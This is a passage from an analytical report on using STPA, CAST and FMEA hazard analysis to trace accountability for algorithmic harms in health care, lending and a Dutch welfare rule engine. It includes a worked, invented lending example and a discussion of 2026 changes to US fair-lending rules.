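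Jatho and colleagues also found that timing was not useful for analyzing development decisions, and marked it "not applicable" throughout. This went too far, as a second case study in their follow-up suggests. In that study, on police facial recognition, they count it as unsafe to define the problem only after building the model, or to screen the data only after illegally obtained photographs may have been used in training.

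Their other proposal deals with people who change their behaviour because someone is scoring them. The monitoring program also tracks how much each doctor prescribes. When a doctor crosses a threshold, the program sends a warning letter and, where state law requires it, later alerts the police. Its prescribing standards ignore how ill the doctor's patients are. Doctors may respond by prescribing more carefully, but they can also drop their highest-scoring patients. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

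Jatho and colleagues therefore suggest also reading each such relationship in reverse, with the doctor as controller and the program as what the doctor influences. The doctor's control actions then include accepting, keeping and dismissing patients. In one scenario, a doctor close to the threshold dismisses the woman because her prescriptions raise the average. The program's feedback improves because the doctor now appears to prescribe more safely, but the woman's treatment has ended. Both the doctor and whoever set a threshold that ignores patients' health should have to explain the dismissal.

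The team did not carry out this reverse reading. They expected it to reveal abandonment by doctors and refusals by pharmacists, but both were already on their first list of losses. Nobody yet knows how much the reverse reading adds, although it takes little effort to try.

The study shows that STPA can organise social harms in some detail, but not that the resulting constraints would reduce them, because the team never compared the findings with what happened to patients. The team also wanted to learn whether STPA finds such risks repeatably, which one team cannot establish. The team included no doctors, pharmacists or patients.

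The partial scope particularly weakened the analysis of privacy. A leaked score is the only hazard that the team linked to all five groups of losses, yet none of the 13 unsafe control actions leads to it. The cause of a leak may lie in one of the five control loops they left out.

### Notes, summaries and chatbots

More recent analyses mostly concern tools that help clinicians write, find information or diagnose. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to discharge summaries written by a language model. FMECA is a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are. A panel of eight experts defined 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied them to 36 summaries that an open model had generated from the records of four patients at Geneva University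 Hospitals.

Agreement between the reviewers improved from the first round to the second, reaching moderate to substantial levels for identifying failures and good levels for rating severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100. This agreement is encouraging evidence that clinicians can apply the method consistently, but four patients are far too few to show whether the model summarises some groups' records worse than others'.

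Ambient scribes, a related kind of tool, record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, often with errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how these errors arise, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error. In another, the tools omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements. A doctor can correct a wrong dose when checking the draft, but that check doesn't address a recording made without the patient's consent. *Beyond human ears* lists unauthorised recording and the reuse of patients' data to train AI among the risks of scribes, with explicit consent and audit trails as safeguards. Its table of risks is not a formal hazard analysis, but it covers privacy better than most formal analyses do.

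*A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* includes a risk assessment of five chatbot answers that automated safety checks commonly misclassified. The assessment rates on a five-point scale how badly each answer could harm a patient who followed it, and leaves out likelihood. This avoids made-up probabilities, but it ranks a severe error that one user sees above a moderate error that thousands see.

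### Alerts that nobody owns

The largest recent STPA in this field covers an older technology that uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the alerts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its clinicians, for example when two drugs interact. The MIT team, which included Leveson, listed six losses and summarised its findings in 13 unsafe control actions and seven systemic factors.

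One unsafe control action is that the health IT team does not fix a broken rule. In the scenario that leads to this, nobody has told the team about the fault. The VA has thousands of rules and three or four people to manage them, and the team usually learns of a fault only when a clinician chooses to report it. The detailed logs are kept for only 30 days, so the cause of an older fault is hard to find.

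In other scenarios, clinicians behave reasonably. A doctor records another physician's prescription in a free-text note, not knowing that the alert rules cannot process it, so no alert appears when a second drug interacts with the first. Another doctor has seen so many wrong alerts that she no longer trusts a correct one.

The most important finding for accountability is that no one owns the rules. Clinical specialists request them and the IT team writes them, but nobody has to check later whether a rule still matches medical guidelines, works, or does harm. Thomas and colleagues recommend a formal owner whose role would continue through staff turnover and reorganisations. They say the aim is not to assign fault to individuals, but a named owner would also give an investigator someone to question. An STPA of a machine-learning tool could look for the same gap, because a model also goes out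 of date when nobody is responsible for checking it.

### Trusting a diagnosis too much or too little

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to study how doctors work with AI that reads medical images. It derives 12 unsafe control actions, 22 loss scenarios and six design guidelines from four losses and five hazards. The hazards include relying too heavily on the AI and dismissing its advice altogether.

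They also tested disagreement between explanations as a possible warning signal. Several techniques highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, and if two of them disagree, perhaps the doctor shouldn't trust the explanation. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, the overlap between two such techniques averaged only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hagiwara and colleagues treat 0.4 or less as low.

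The average is so far below the cut-off that the warning would appear for almost every image. Even the researchers' example of a suspicious case, a mole that the model classified as melanoma with high confidence, scored 0.363, well above average. Doctors who saw the warning every time would soon ignore it, as some VA clinicians have learned to do with alerts. A second pair of techniques, which compare medical concepts instead of image regions, agreed much more often, with an average of 0.70, and may provide a better signal. The researchers have built a prototype but have not yet tested it with clinicians.

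This analysis excludes faults in the data and the algorithm. If the model diagnosed melanoma less accurately on dark skin because its training images showed mostly light skin, the analysts would record the loss "inaccurate diagnosis" but could not trace it to the training images.

### Insurers' coverage decisions

US insurers require prior authorisation for many tests and treatments. The doctor's office must send a request, and the insurer decides whether the service is medically necessary. Insurers increasingly use automated rules to screen or decide these requests. When a rule is wrong, patients can lose access to care.

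*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) collects several accusations against insurers. Critics accuse Cigna of using a system called PxDx to let its doctors reject claims in bulk with an electronic signature, without opening the patients' files. They accuse UnitedHealth of using algorithms to limit mental health therapy that it considered excessive. Both allegations describe the kind of control problem that STPA is good at finding.

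No published STPA or FMEA of a coverage algorithm seems to exist, although insurers may have private ones. The closest work is probably *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). A fairness evaluation can show whether an automated system treats groups of patients differently, but not who could stop a wrong refusal or whether that person has time to read the file.

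An STPA could begin with the loss that a patient goes without necessary care, and the hazard that the insurer has refused a necessary service. One unsafe control action would be the insurer's doctor signing a refusal without opening the file. The analysts would then look for reasons, such as a target for decisions per hour, and could write the constraint that the software must not accept a signature on an unopened file. They would also have to decide who is accountable for the target.

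The feedback to the insurer is also weak, because a request carries diagnosis codes, which leave out the doctor's uncertainty. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives an example in which the coded diagnoses, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, account for 70% of the probability. The other 30% may include something much more dangerous, and it can be the whole reason for ordering a test. When the calculation includes every possible diagnosis, the patient's risk is 5.57% and the insurer approves the request. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* proposes sending the full set of probabilities, or at least reporting how much of the probability the codes leave out.

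Doctors' offices also adapt to insurers' rules, so it would be useful to run the analysis in the other direction too. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes software that predicts which claims an insurer will deny and suggests how to avoid it. For one claim of $8,909, it predicted a 79.8% chance of denial. Cutting the processing time from 55 days to a typical length lowered that to 7.2%, although the patient's need for care had not changed. Prior authorisation alone had much less effect. If insurers respond with stricter rules, patients whose doctors cannot afford such software may have more claims denied.

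### Physical harm as a guide to other harms

Health care has long used hazard analysis for physical dangers. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes six studies that used STPA and 11 that used fault trees. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, the hospital's physicists and treatment planners began the analysis before the first patient was treated and continued it through the first year of treatment, incorporating what they learned. The same practice would work equally well for a risk score or a coverage rule, as would the VA report's requirement for a named owner.

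The incident reports that support such work are harder to transfer. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, gives a common definition of a patient safety event. The definition centres on unintended physical or emotional injury from medical care that leads to further monitoring or treatment, or to death. It may not cover a case where an insurer refuses to pay for a scan and the patient never gets it, since the injury comes from care that did not happen. It may also exclude a case where a patient is humiliated by a leak of their records but needs no treatment. A hospital that collects only reports that meet this definition will have little evidence about either kind of harm.

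The lists of losses have similar gaps:

| Analysis | Privacy | Access to care | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jatho and colleagues, prescription scores | A loss and a hazard, but no unsafe control action | A loss, with unsafe control actions | A loss, with unsafe control actions |
| Thomas and colleagues, VA alerts | A hazard, linked only to losses for the institution | Only indirectly, as fewer patients treated | Not listed |
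| Hagiwara and colleagues, image diagnosis | Not listed | Only as delayed treatment | Not listed |

In the VA analysis, unauthorised access to patients' data leads to losses of reputation and academic partnerships, but the analysis lists no loss to the patients themselves. An analyst could easily add one, which would give the hospital a reason to care about leaks that never become public. FMEA teams need to make the same correction. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* counts damage to data integrity towards the severity score, but integrity means that data are correct, and correct data can still be leaked.

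Detecting unequal treatment requires a different kind of feedback. A nurse can notice a wrong dose in a single patient, but someone has to compare groups of patients to find that an alert comes later, on average, for one ethnic group. That comparison requires recording ethnicity and keeping the logs for much longer than 30 days. Both measures increase the amount of data that could leak, so the analysts should treat the new records as a separate privacy hazard and decide who controls access to them.

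## Hazard analyses in finance

An investment bank is a good test of whether the STAMP methods work on a system without machinery. Spencer (2012) analysed the collapse of the Wall Street bank Bear Stearns as if it were an engineering accident in *Engineering Financial Safety*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. The bank's executives had told an official inquiry that the collapse was like an act of God. Spencer thought this was a dangerous attitude towards a system that people had created and ran.

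Spencer used CAST, a method for analysing a loss after it has happened. Analysts identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, draw the control structure as it was at the time, and list the events leading up to the loss. They then start with the process that went out of control and work upwards, asking at each level what the controllers did, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed sensible to them. Before making recommendations, they look at how well the controllers coordinated and whether the controls had weakened over the years. Because CAST examines a real loss rather than the imagined scenarios used in STPA, analysts need evidence about what happened.

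### The balance sheet as a machine

Bear Stearns held many securities backed by home mortgages and had come to rely on repo loans, very short-term loans against collateral. On 3 March 2008 its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), inspected its reserve of cash and easily sold assets and found "no significant issues". A week later a rating agency downgraded 15 of the bank's mortgage securities, and investors began to panic. Goldman Sachs refused a routine $5 million transaction involving Bear Stearns and agreed to it the next day, but the refusal had already been reported in the news. On 13 March the bank told the SEC it would be unable to operate normally the next day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the bank $12.9 billion, and JP Morgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share, later raised to $10.

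CAST needs a process that somebody controls. Spencer used the balance sheet, because assets must equal liabilities plus equity whatever anyone thinks of the bank. The analysis has four hazards:

- The bank cannot pay its debts as they fall due.
- The bank owes more than it owns.
- The market cannot work out what a financial product is worth.
- The market cannot tell how creditworthy the bank is.

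The first can occur without the second, just as a homeowner who misses a mortgage payment may own a house worth far more than the debt.

Constraints were harder to write for a bank than for a machine. Everyone agrees that aircraft must keep apart, but a bank that could repay all its debts at every moment could not make a profit. Spencer therefore accepted risk-taking and greed as given and looked for constraints that allowed both. In doing so, Spencer also chose whose losses to count, since all four hazards concern the bank and its investors and none concerns the households whose mortgages backed the securities.

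From the control structure, Spencer found that nobody at Bear Stearns controlled the balance sheet directly, because every purchase, sale or loan needed someone in the market to accept it. In engineering terms, the market was both the actuator, which carries out commands, and the sensor, which reports the results. Once market participants saw that the bank was in trouble, they stopped accepting the transactions that might have saved it.

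Rumours also matter more in such a system than they do for a dam, because a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe that it will. Spencer had no standard way of modelling this and left open how analysts should treat something that is both an actuator and a sensor.

### What the controllers did and believed

| Controller | What it did | What it believed |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Built up large holdings tied to mortgages, relied on short-term loans, and made no plan for a run | House prices could not fall, and lenders would accept the same collateral tomorrow as today |
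| Investors and trading partners | Bought products they did not fully understand, then withdrew money because of media rumours | Complex strategies protected them from losses |
| Federal regulators | Were slow to update the rules on investment banks' balance sheets, and left credit ratings to agencies that the banks paid | Banks would regulate themselves, and one failure would not spread |

Spencer also traced how feedback about gains and losses reached the traders. A trader who made a profit could claim the credit at once. Shareholders' displeasure about a loss had to pass through the executive committee, the chief executive and the business unit, so it reached the trader late or not at all.

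The thesis recommends a single oversight body for finance, which should study how the parts of the system depend on one another. It also recommends requiring banks to examine their own control structures periodically and to plan for the failure of any source of funding. Pay should reflect losses as well as gains or, failing that, be capped. The case for a single oversight body is the weakest. Spencer argues for one partly because the diagram had no obvious controller at the top, but Britain had a single financial regulator in 2007 and still had a run on the bank Northern Rock.

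Spencer considers CAST more objective than the official inquiry, which blamed risky mortgage assets, short-term funding, high debt, poor management, pay and weak supervision. The causes Spencer identifies using CAST overlap heavily with these, and Spencer does not claim to have found new ones. CAST also describes what people believed, which helps explain why intelligent bankers took such risks. The analysis still relies on hindsight, though, because the thesis lists "Did not deleverage in time" among the bank's errors, and nobody could have known the deadline.

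The thesis is also less useful for accountability than the inquiry. Spencer wanted to tell a story with no good or bad guys and lacked inside information, so the analysis treats the whole bank as one controller and the federal regulators as another. A forum would need to know whether the traders, the risk committee or the chief executive chose to depend on short-term loans. The inquiry could ask the executives that in public, and Spencer drew on their answers.

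### Stolen cards and a five-second pause

The theft of payment-card data from the American retailer TJX is closer to the harms people fear from AI, because customers lost control of their personal information. In *Cyber Safety*, Salim and Madnick (2016) used CAST to explain how hackers took data on about 46 million customers' transactions. In 2005 the hackers found a shop in Miami whose wireless network let anyone connect. They broke its outdated encryption, stole employees' passwords and reached the company's central servers, and TJX did not notice for eighteen months.

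In the TJX breach, the hazard was that the payment system allowed unauthorised access. An investigator who looked only at the shop would blame whoever had set up the wireless network. At the company level, TJX had decided against upgrading the encryption. It also had no formal policy on how long to keep data, so the hackers could download two-year-old card details. Shops also recorded information they did not need for a sale or a return, such as driving licence details.

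The payment industry had a security standard that prohibited much of this, and TJX's main bank, Fifth Third Bancorp, was responsible for making TJX comply. Salim and Madnick found that the bank had little power over TJX, even though it sits above TJX on a control diagram. TJX was the bank's customer and could have moved to a competitor, the standard wasn't law, and the bank could not easily see inside TJX's systems.

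Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market*, applied STAMP to the "flash crash", in which American share prices fell and largely recovered within half an hour. Vecellio modelled the trading of one contract, the E-mini, whose value follows an index of 500 large companies. If the next trade would move the price too far, the exchange pauses trading for five seconds. Because exchange policy fixes the length of the pause, trading could resume before the market has settled. This fits STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action, in which a control is stopped too soon or applied too long. Five seconds was enough on the day, as E-mini prices steadied when trading resumed. The analysis therefore identified a weakness in the control, not the cause of the crash.

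Vecellio also observed that the exchange had no feedback control over the mix of orders it received. Traders could destabilise the market by sending too many sell orders, even if each order was valid. Lending has the same kind of problem, in which every decision follows the rules but the decisions together cause harm.

### An illustrative STPA of a lending model

Suppose a bank that offers personal loans buys a scoring model from a vendor. The model scores each applicant, and the bank approves those who score 660 or more. The bank and all the figures in this example are invented.

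The analysts choose four losses:

- L-1: Someone who would have repaid goes without a loan.
- L-2: A borrower takes on a debt they cannot repay.
- L-3: One group has worse access to credit than another without a good reason.
- L-4: The bank loses money.

They derive three hazards:

- H-1: The bank has refused a creditworthy applicant (L-1).
- H-2: The bank has approved a loan that the applicant cannot afford (L-2, L-4).
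- H-3: The bank approves one group at less than 80% of another group's rate and has not shown that it needs to (L-1, L-3).

H-3 sets a limit that a reviewer can check, but leaves room for a gap that the bank can justify.

The control structure has six parties:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Examines the bank and can order changes | The bank's reports and customers' complaints |
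| Risk committee | Approves the model and sets the cut-off | Profits, defaults and the overall approval rate |
| Model team | Tests the model and recommends a cut-off | Repayments by borrowers whom the bank approved |
| Vendor | Supplies and updates the model | Fault reports and contract renewals |
| Loan officer | Confirms or overrides each recommendation | The score and the applicant's file |
| Applicant | Applies, corrects errors and complains | A decision and, after a refusal, the reasons for it |

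Applicants have some control because they can correct a file, but they have the least information. The diagram should not show their power to complain as equal to the committee's power to change the cut-off.

### A hazard that no single refusal reveals

In one quarter, 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. The bank approves 600 in group A and 420 in group B, so group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's (0.42 ÷ 0.60). An auditor could review all 980 refusals and find that every applicant scored below 660 and every loan officer followed the policy. H-3 would still be present, because it is a property of the population of applicants, not of any one decision.

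As with late alerts in a hospital, nobody can see the gap in approval rates by looking at individual cases. A loan officer who handles ten applicants from each group might approve six from one and four from the other, and that difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points.

Whoever sees the combined figures should ideally also be able to correct the gap, and here that means the risk committee. Moving the cut-off changes the ratio even though the bank still treats every applicant by the same rule:

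| Cut-off | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 450 | 270 | 0.60 |
| 660 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| 640 | 700 | 560 | 0.80 |

A cut-off of 640 would add 240 borrowers. Suppose 24 of them default and cost the bank $6,000 each, while the other 216 repay and earn it $600 each. The bank loses $144,000 and gains $129,600, so the change costs it $14,400, or about $67 for each additional borrower who repays. The 24 who default are also worse off, which is loss L-2.

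A ratio of 0.70 does not prove that the model is wrong, since the groups may differ in how many people would repay. The model team can learn more from the borrowers who only just passed. In this example, 150 people in each group scored from 660 to 679. If 12 default in group A and six in group B, the score has probably underestimated group B. The team should then look for the fault in the model, for example by checking whether it penalises a type of job that is common in group B but no riskier than other jobs.

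The 0.8 benchmark comes from a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for employment in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The benchmark is a convenient way to decide when to ask questions, but a poor definition of fair lending. A bank that approves 95% of applicants in one group and 80% in the other has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

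### Two unsafe control actions

Two of the unsafe control actions in this system are:

| Unsafe control action | Type | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: The risk committee sets the cut-off at 660 when this gives a ratio of 0.70 and nobody has looked for a less unequal alternative | Given when it causes a hazard | H-3 |
| UCA-2: The vendor puts a new version of the model into use before the model team has retested the cut-off | Given too early | H-1, H-2, H-3 |

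In one loss scenario for UCA-1, the committee believes the model cannot disadvantage group B because group membership is not an input. This is a flaw in the committee's process model, because postcodes and work histories can carry much of the same information. In a second scenario, the members would have worried about the gap in approval rates between groups, but they never saw it because their report gives only the overall rate of 51%, which is accurate. A third scenario involves incentives, because the committee hears about defaults every month and has to explain them, but nobody asks it about good applicants it turned away.

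UCA-2 could happen because the contract allows automatic updates and the bank assumes that a score of 660 still represents the same level of risk. Suppose the new version approves 610 people in group A and 390 in group B. The ratio falls to 0.64, but the overall approval rate falls only from 51% to 50%, so the usual report would not raise concern. The bank may also have little influence over a large vendor, much as Fifth Third had little over TJX.

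The analysts turn these scenarios into constraints. STPA does not require them to name who must answer for each one, so the second column is an addition for the sake of accountability:

| Safety constraint | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|
| The committee must not set or keep a cut-off without seeing approval rates by group, and must record its reasons for accepting a ratio below 0.80 | The chair of the risk committee |
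| The model team must test other cut-offs and models whenever the ratio falls below 0.80 | The head of the model team |
| The vendor must not put a new version into use until the model team has retested the cut-off | The vendor, under its contract |

The loan officer does not appear in this table. It is reasonable to ask the officer why nobody noticed a mistake in an applicant's file, but questions about the gap between the groups should go to the committee.

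### Whether the bank can see the gap

All of this depends on approval rates by group, but banks in the United States often cannot record which group an applicant belongs to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. According to the CFPB's (2017) summary, lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances. Not asking makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate on purpose, but it also removes the data that would reveal an unintended difference in approval rates.

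Mortgages are the main exception. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A second exception, for small businesses, comes from a law meant to reveal how lenders treat firms owned by women and minorities. The CFPB has set a compliance date of 1 January 2028. Neither exception covers the personal loans in the example. Regulation B lets lenders ask these questions to test their own compliance, but it is unclear whether that would cover a routine quarterly count.

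Lenders and regulators have long worked around the ban by estimating people's groups from their surnames and addresses, but these estimates can hide the hazard. Suppose the method puts one person in five into the wrong group, regardless of whether the bank approved them. The apparent group A then contains 800 real members, of whom the bank approved 480, and 200 members of group B, of whom it approved 84, for a total of 564 approvals. The apparent group B has 336 + 120 = 456 approvals. The ratio appears to be 456 ÷ 564 = 0.81, so a bank with a true ratio of 0.70 seems to pass. A committee that uses such estimates should therefore ask for the error rate along with the ratio.

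Refusal notices don't supply the missing feedback either. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons, such as a short employment history, and can use them to find a mistake in the file, which helps with H-1. But the notice doesn't show how the bank treated the other 1,999 applicants, so someone in group B could receive a complete and truthful explanation and still see no sign of H-3.

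### Gaps that nobody intended

Until recently, an applicant could have challenged the cut-off under Regulation B without proving that the bank meant to discriminate. The legal basis was disparate impact, or the "effects test", which US courts developed in employment cases, beginning with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Regulation B had referred to it since 1977. A neutral practice that hurt one group disproportionately could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. UCA-1 has nearly the same structure as this test, so a bank that obeyed the constraints on the cut-off would also have been preparing its legal defence.

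The CFPB ended this in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the new text, the Act does not include an effects test. Neutral criteria break the rule only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for group membership, intending to favour or harm people. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB reasoned that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that the Supreme Court read the same phrase in employment law as covering effects, and that Congress modelled the lending law on that approach.

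The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026, this one in Massachusetts, in which the NCLC represents the plaintiffs. The rule did not change the provisions on refusal notices, record-keeping or requests for applicants' information.

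Other laws still reach unintended gaps, so the position depends on the type of loan:

| Type of loan | Can the lender record applicants' groups? | Can someone challenge a gap without proving intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Most lenders must | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Small-business loan | Lenders must comply with the new data rule from 2028 | Not under the new Regulation B, but possibly under state law |
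| Personal loan, car loan or credit card | Generally not | Not under the new Regulation B, but possibly under state law |

In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims in January 2026, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. State enforcement may also become more important. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including those in lending.

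Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The objection is strong when a bank sets a lower cut-off for group B alone, because two people with the same score are then treated differently. It is much weaker when the bank lowers the cut-off for everyone or replaces an input that predicts repayment badly, because the bank uses group data to choose between policies and then applies the chosen policy to all applicants alike. Under the new Regulation B, commercial lenders can also no longer define special credit programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex.

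For the personal loans in the example, federal rules now give the committee little reason to measure the gap. Measuring it also creates a written record that could be used against the bank in court, even though knowing about a gap is not the same as intending it. The federal supervisor is unlikely to ask about the gap under this Act, because the CFPB no longer uses disparate-impact statistics to enforce the Act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Other duties, such as guidance on banks' use of models and the EU's credit-scoring rules, may still require some testing. Otherwise, the constraint on the committee will work only if the bank adopts it voluntarily or a state enforces it under its own disparate-impact law.

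## A welfare benefits tool analysed with outside parties

The bank in the last example could choose not to count the people it refused, and hardly anyone could object. A city welfare office answers to more bodies, including an ombudsman, an elected council and the courts, but they may not get the information they need. De Troya and colleagues used STPA to look for such gaps in information around Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

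Avola is a business rule engine, which is software that applies written rules to the facts of a case. It contains no machine learning. An outside company, Bizzomate, developed it, and legal experts checked its rules against the legislation. Avola recommends a decision, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

The city classes Avola as high risk in its algorithm register, a public website describing the algorithms it uses. The register covers 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The Avola entry gives the data sources, the relevant laws, the caseworker's role and the ways to complain. The city shares the goals of the national register, which the Dutch government intends for citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors. Rotterdam's auditors found in 2024 that nobody had made clear whom that city's register should inform.

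### Five stages and eight people

The study had eight participants: four city staff, two researchers from the ombudsman's office, and one adviser each from two civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

| Stage | What happened | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviews about the register and Avola | Four city staff |
| 2 | Drafting of a first map from the register, city documents and the interviews | The research team |
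| 3 | A workshop on what outsiders expect from a register | The four outsiders |
| 4 | Two mapping workshops | Two of the city staff; the four outsiders |
| 5 | A full STPA | The research team |

In the mapping workshops, each person had a large printed copy of the first map and a worksheet of 11 questions, such as what was missing from the map and where they would place themselves on it. They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes. The team merged the six annotated maps into one control structure.

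No caseworkers, software developers or benefit claimants took part. De Troya and colleagues chose ombudsman staff and campaigners partly because people who know they have suffered an injustice often need legal or technical help to prove it. That is a sensible reason to include such helpers, but consulting them is a poor substitute for asking caseworkers how often they overrule Avola.

The participants also worked only on the map, which is the second step of STPA. The research team wrote the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, drawing on what participants had said, so participants influenced the list of losses only indirectly. A city that repeats the exercise could let outside participants draft that list first.

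### One wrong refusal, followed upwards

The analysis contains four loss scenarios, each involving a higher level of the control structure. Suppose a man loses his job and applies for benefits, but a government database still shows him as employed. Avola applies the rules correctly but relies on the incorrect record, so it recommends a refusal.

In the first scenario, the caseworker accepts the recommendation. Caseworkers may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law and has no training data that could be biased. One civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers make decisions. They may be short of time, and a caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check, while one who agrees does not. If the office reviews only the disagreements, it will never find caseworkers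 who confirm Avola's mistakes, so it should also review a sample of the agreements.

In the second, the man complains. The city passes his complaint to his caseworker, who may well correct the error. But a rule engine applies a faulty rule to everyone in the same position, and each caseworker might see only one of the resulting complaints. Unless someone adds up the complaints, nobody asks Bizzomate to change the rule. The city did not track error figures. It sent incident reports to Bizzomate, but a participant could not tell whether these described people's cases or only technical faults.

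In the third, the man goes to the ombudsman, who has a mandate from the city council to investigate, and the city has a duty to cooperate. The ombudsman asks how Avola implements the rule in question. City staff hand over their fundamental rights assessment, a public body's review of how an algorithm could affect people's rights. It mentions "legal tests" before launch but does not describe them. The city, as the actor, has kept too poor a record to answer the ombudsman, who is the forum here and is fully entitled to ask.

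In the fourth, a civil society organisation considers going to court and needs evidence that Avola makes errors. The register entry records only that the city has completed its rights and data protection assessments, so the organisation must file a freedom of information request. Even then it would find no error rate. When the city was asked in the rights assessment how it measured errors, it answered that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

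An office cannot know that its errors are marginal unless it counts them. Even a low error rate can matter. If a city decided 10,000 applications a year and got 0.5% wrong, 50 households would receive the wrong decision. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. They attribute the answer to a lack of expertise or resources, and acknowledge that Bizzomate may have tested Avola rigorously. But in their interview questions they quote another passage of the assessment, which says that Avola lacked proper tools for evaluation, auditing and assurance, so the city had noticed the gap itself and still put Avola into use.

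All four scenarios are hypothetical, and the study documents no wrongful refusal. The last three are still based on real gaps in the city's records, while the first relies more on research elsewhere about people's tendency to trust automated advice.

For accountability, the weakest part of the analysis is its wording. Three of the six unsafe control actions that the paper sets out describe what somebody is unable to do. An inability is not a control action, and this wording names the person who is stuck instead of the one who could have helped. Rewriting the entries corrects this:

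| Entry in the study | The same problem as a control action |
|---|---|
| A citizen is unable to contest Avola through the complaints procedure | The city does not tell a refused applicant which facts and rules led to the refusal |
| The ombudsman is unable to respond to a citizen's complaint | The city does not supply the results of its legal tests when the ombudsman needs them |
| Civil society organisations are unable to contest Avola on technical grounds | The city does not measure and publish Avola's error rate |

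With the second version, an investigator would know to question the city.

### What the participants added to the register

Each group filled in the part of the map it knew from its work. The civil society advisers added complaint routes that were missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They doubted that ordinary citizens would ever use a freedom of information request. They also asked who had taken part in the risk assessments, whether the assessments applied to the version of Avola now in use, and to whom Bizzomate was accountable.

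City staff added the politicians to the map. The city's aldermen commissioned both Avola and the register, and they decide whether to approve a system after hearing the results of its risk assessments. The same people therefore order the tool, approve it and control the register, the website that is supposed to expose its faults. The map places the city council above the aldermen, followed by the interior ministry and then both houses of parliament.

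The ombudsman staff made the fewest additions, mainly youth support organisations and counsellors. They objected to the exercise itself because its systems view conflicted with their concern for the human interest. One said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power", since an ombudsman cares more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system works.

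The objection is fair. A control structure includes a box for the citizen but doesn't show that a refused applicant has two children and is behind with the rent. Such facts determine how serious a wrong refusal is and how quickly someone must reverse it. Analysts can record some of them as losses, or as time limits on control actions, but only if they have heard applicants' stories first. The ombudsman staff had heard them, and one of these sceptics suggested that the data might be out of date, which became the starting point of the first scenario.

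De Troya and colleagues conclude that the scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone. This is convincing, but the register alone is a weak comparison. The researchers learned that error figures were missing and legal tests were undescribed because city staff let them read the rights assessment, which analysts could have read without holding workshops. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the value of the outsiders from the value of the documents. The outsiders most clearly contributed knowledge of where a complaint gets stuck.

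### When being unable to object is a loss

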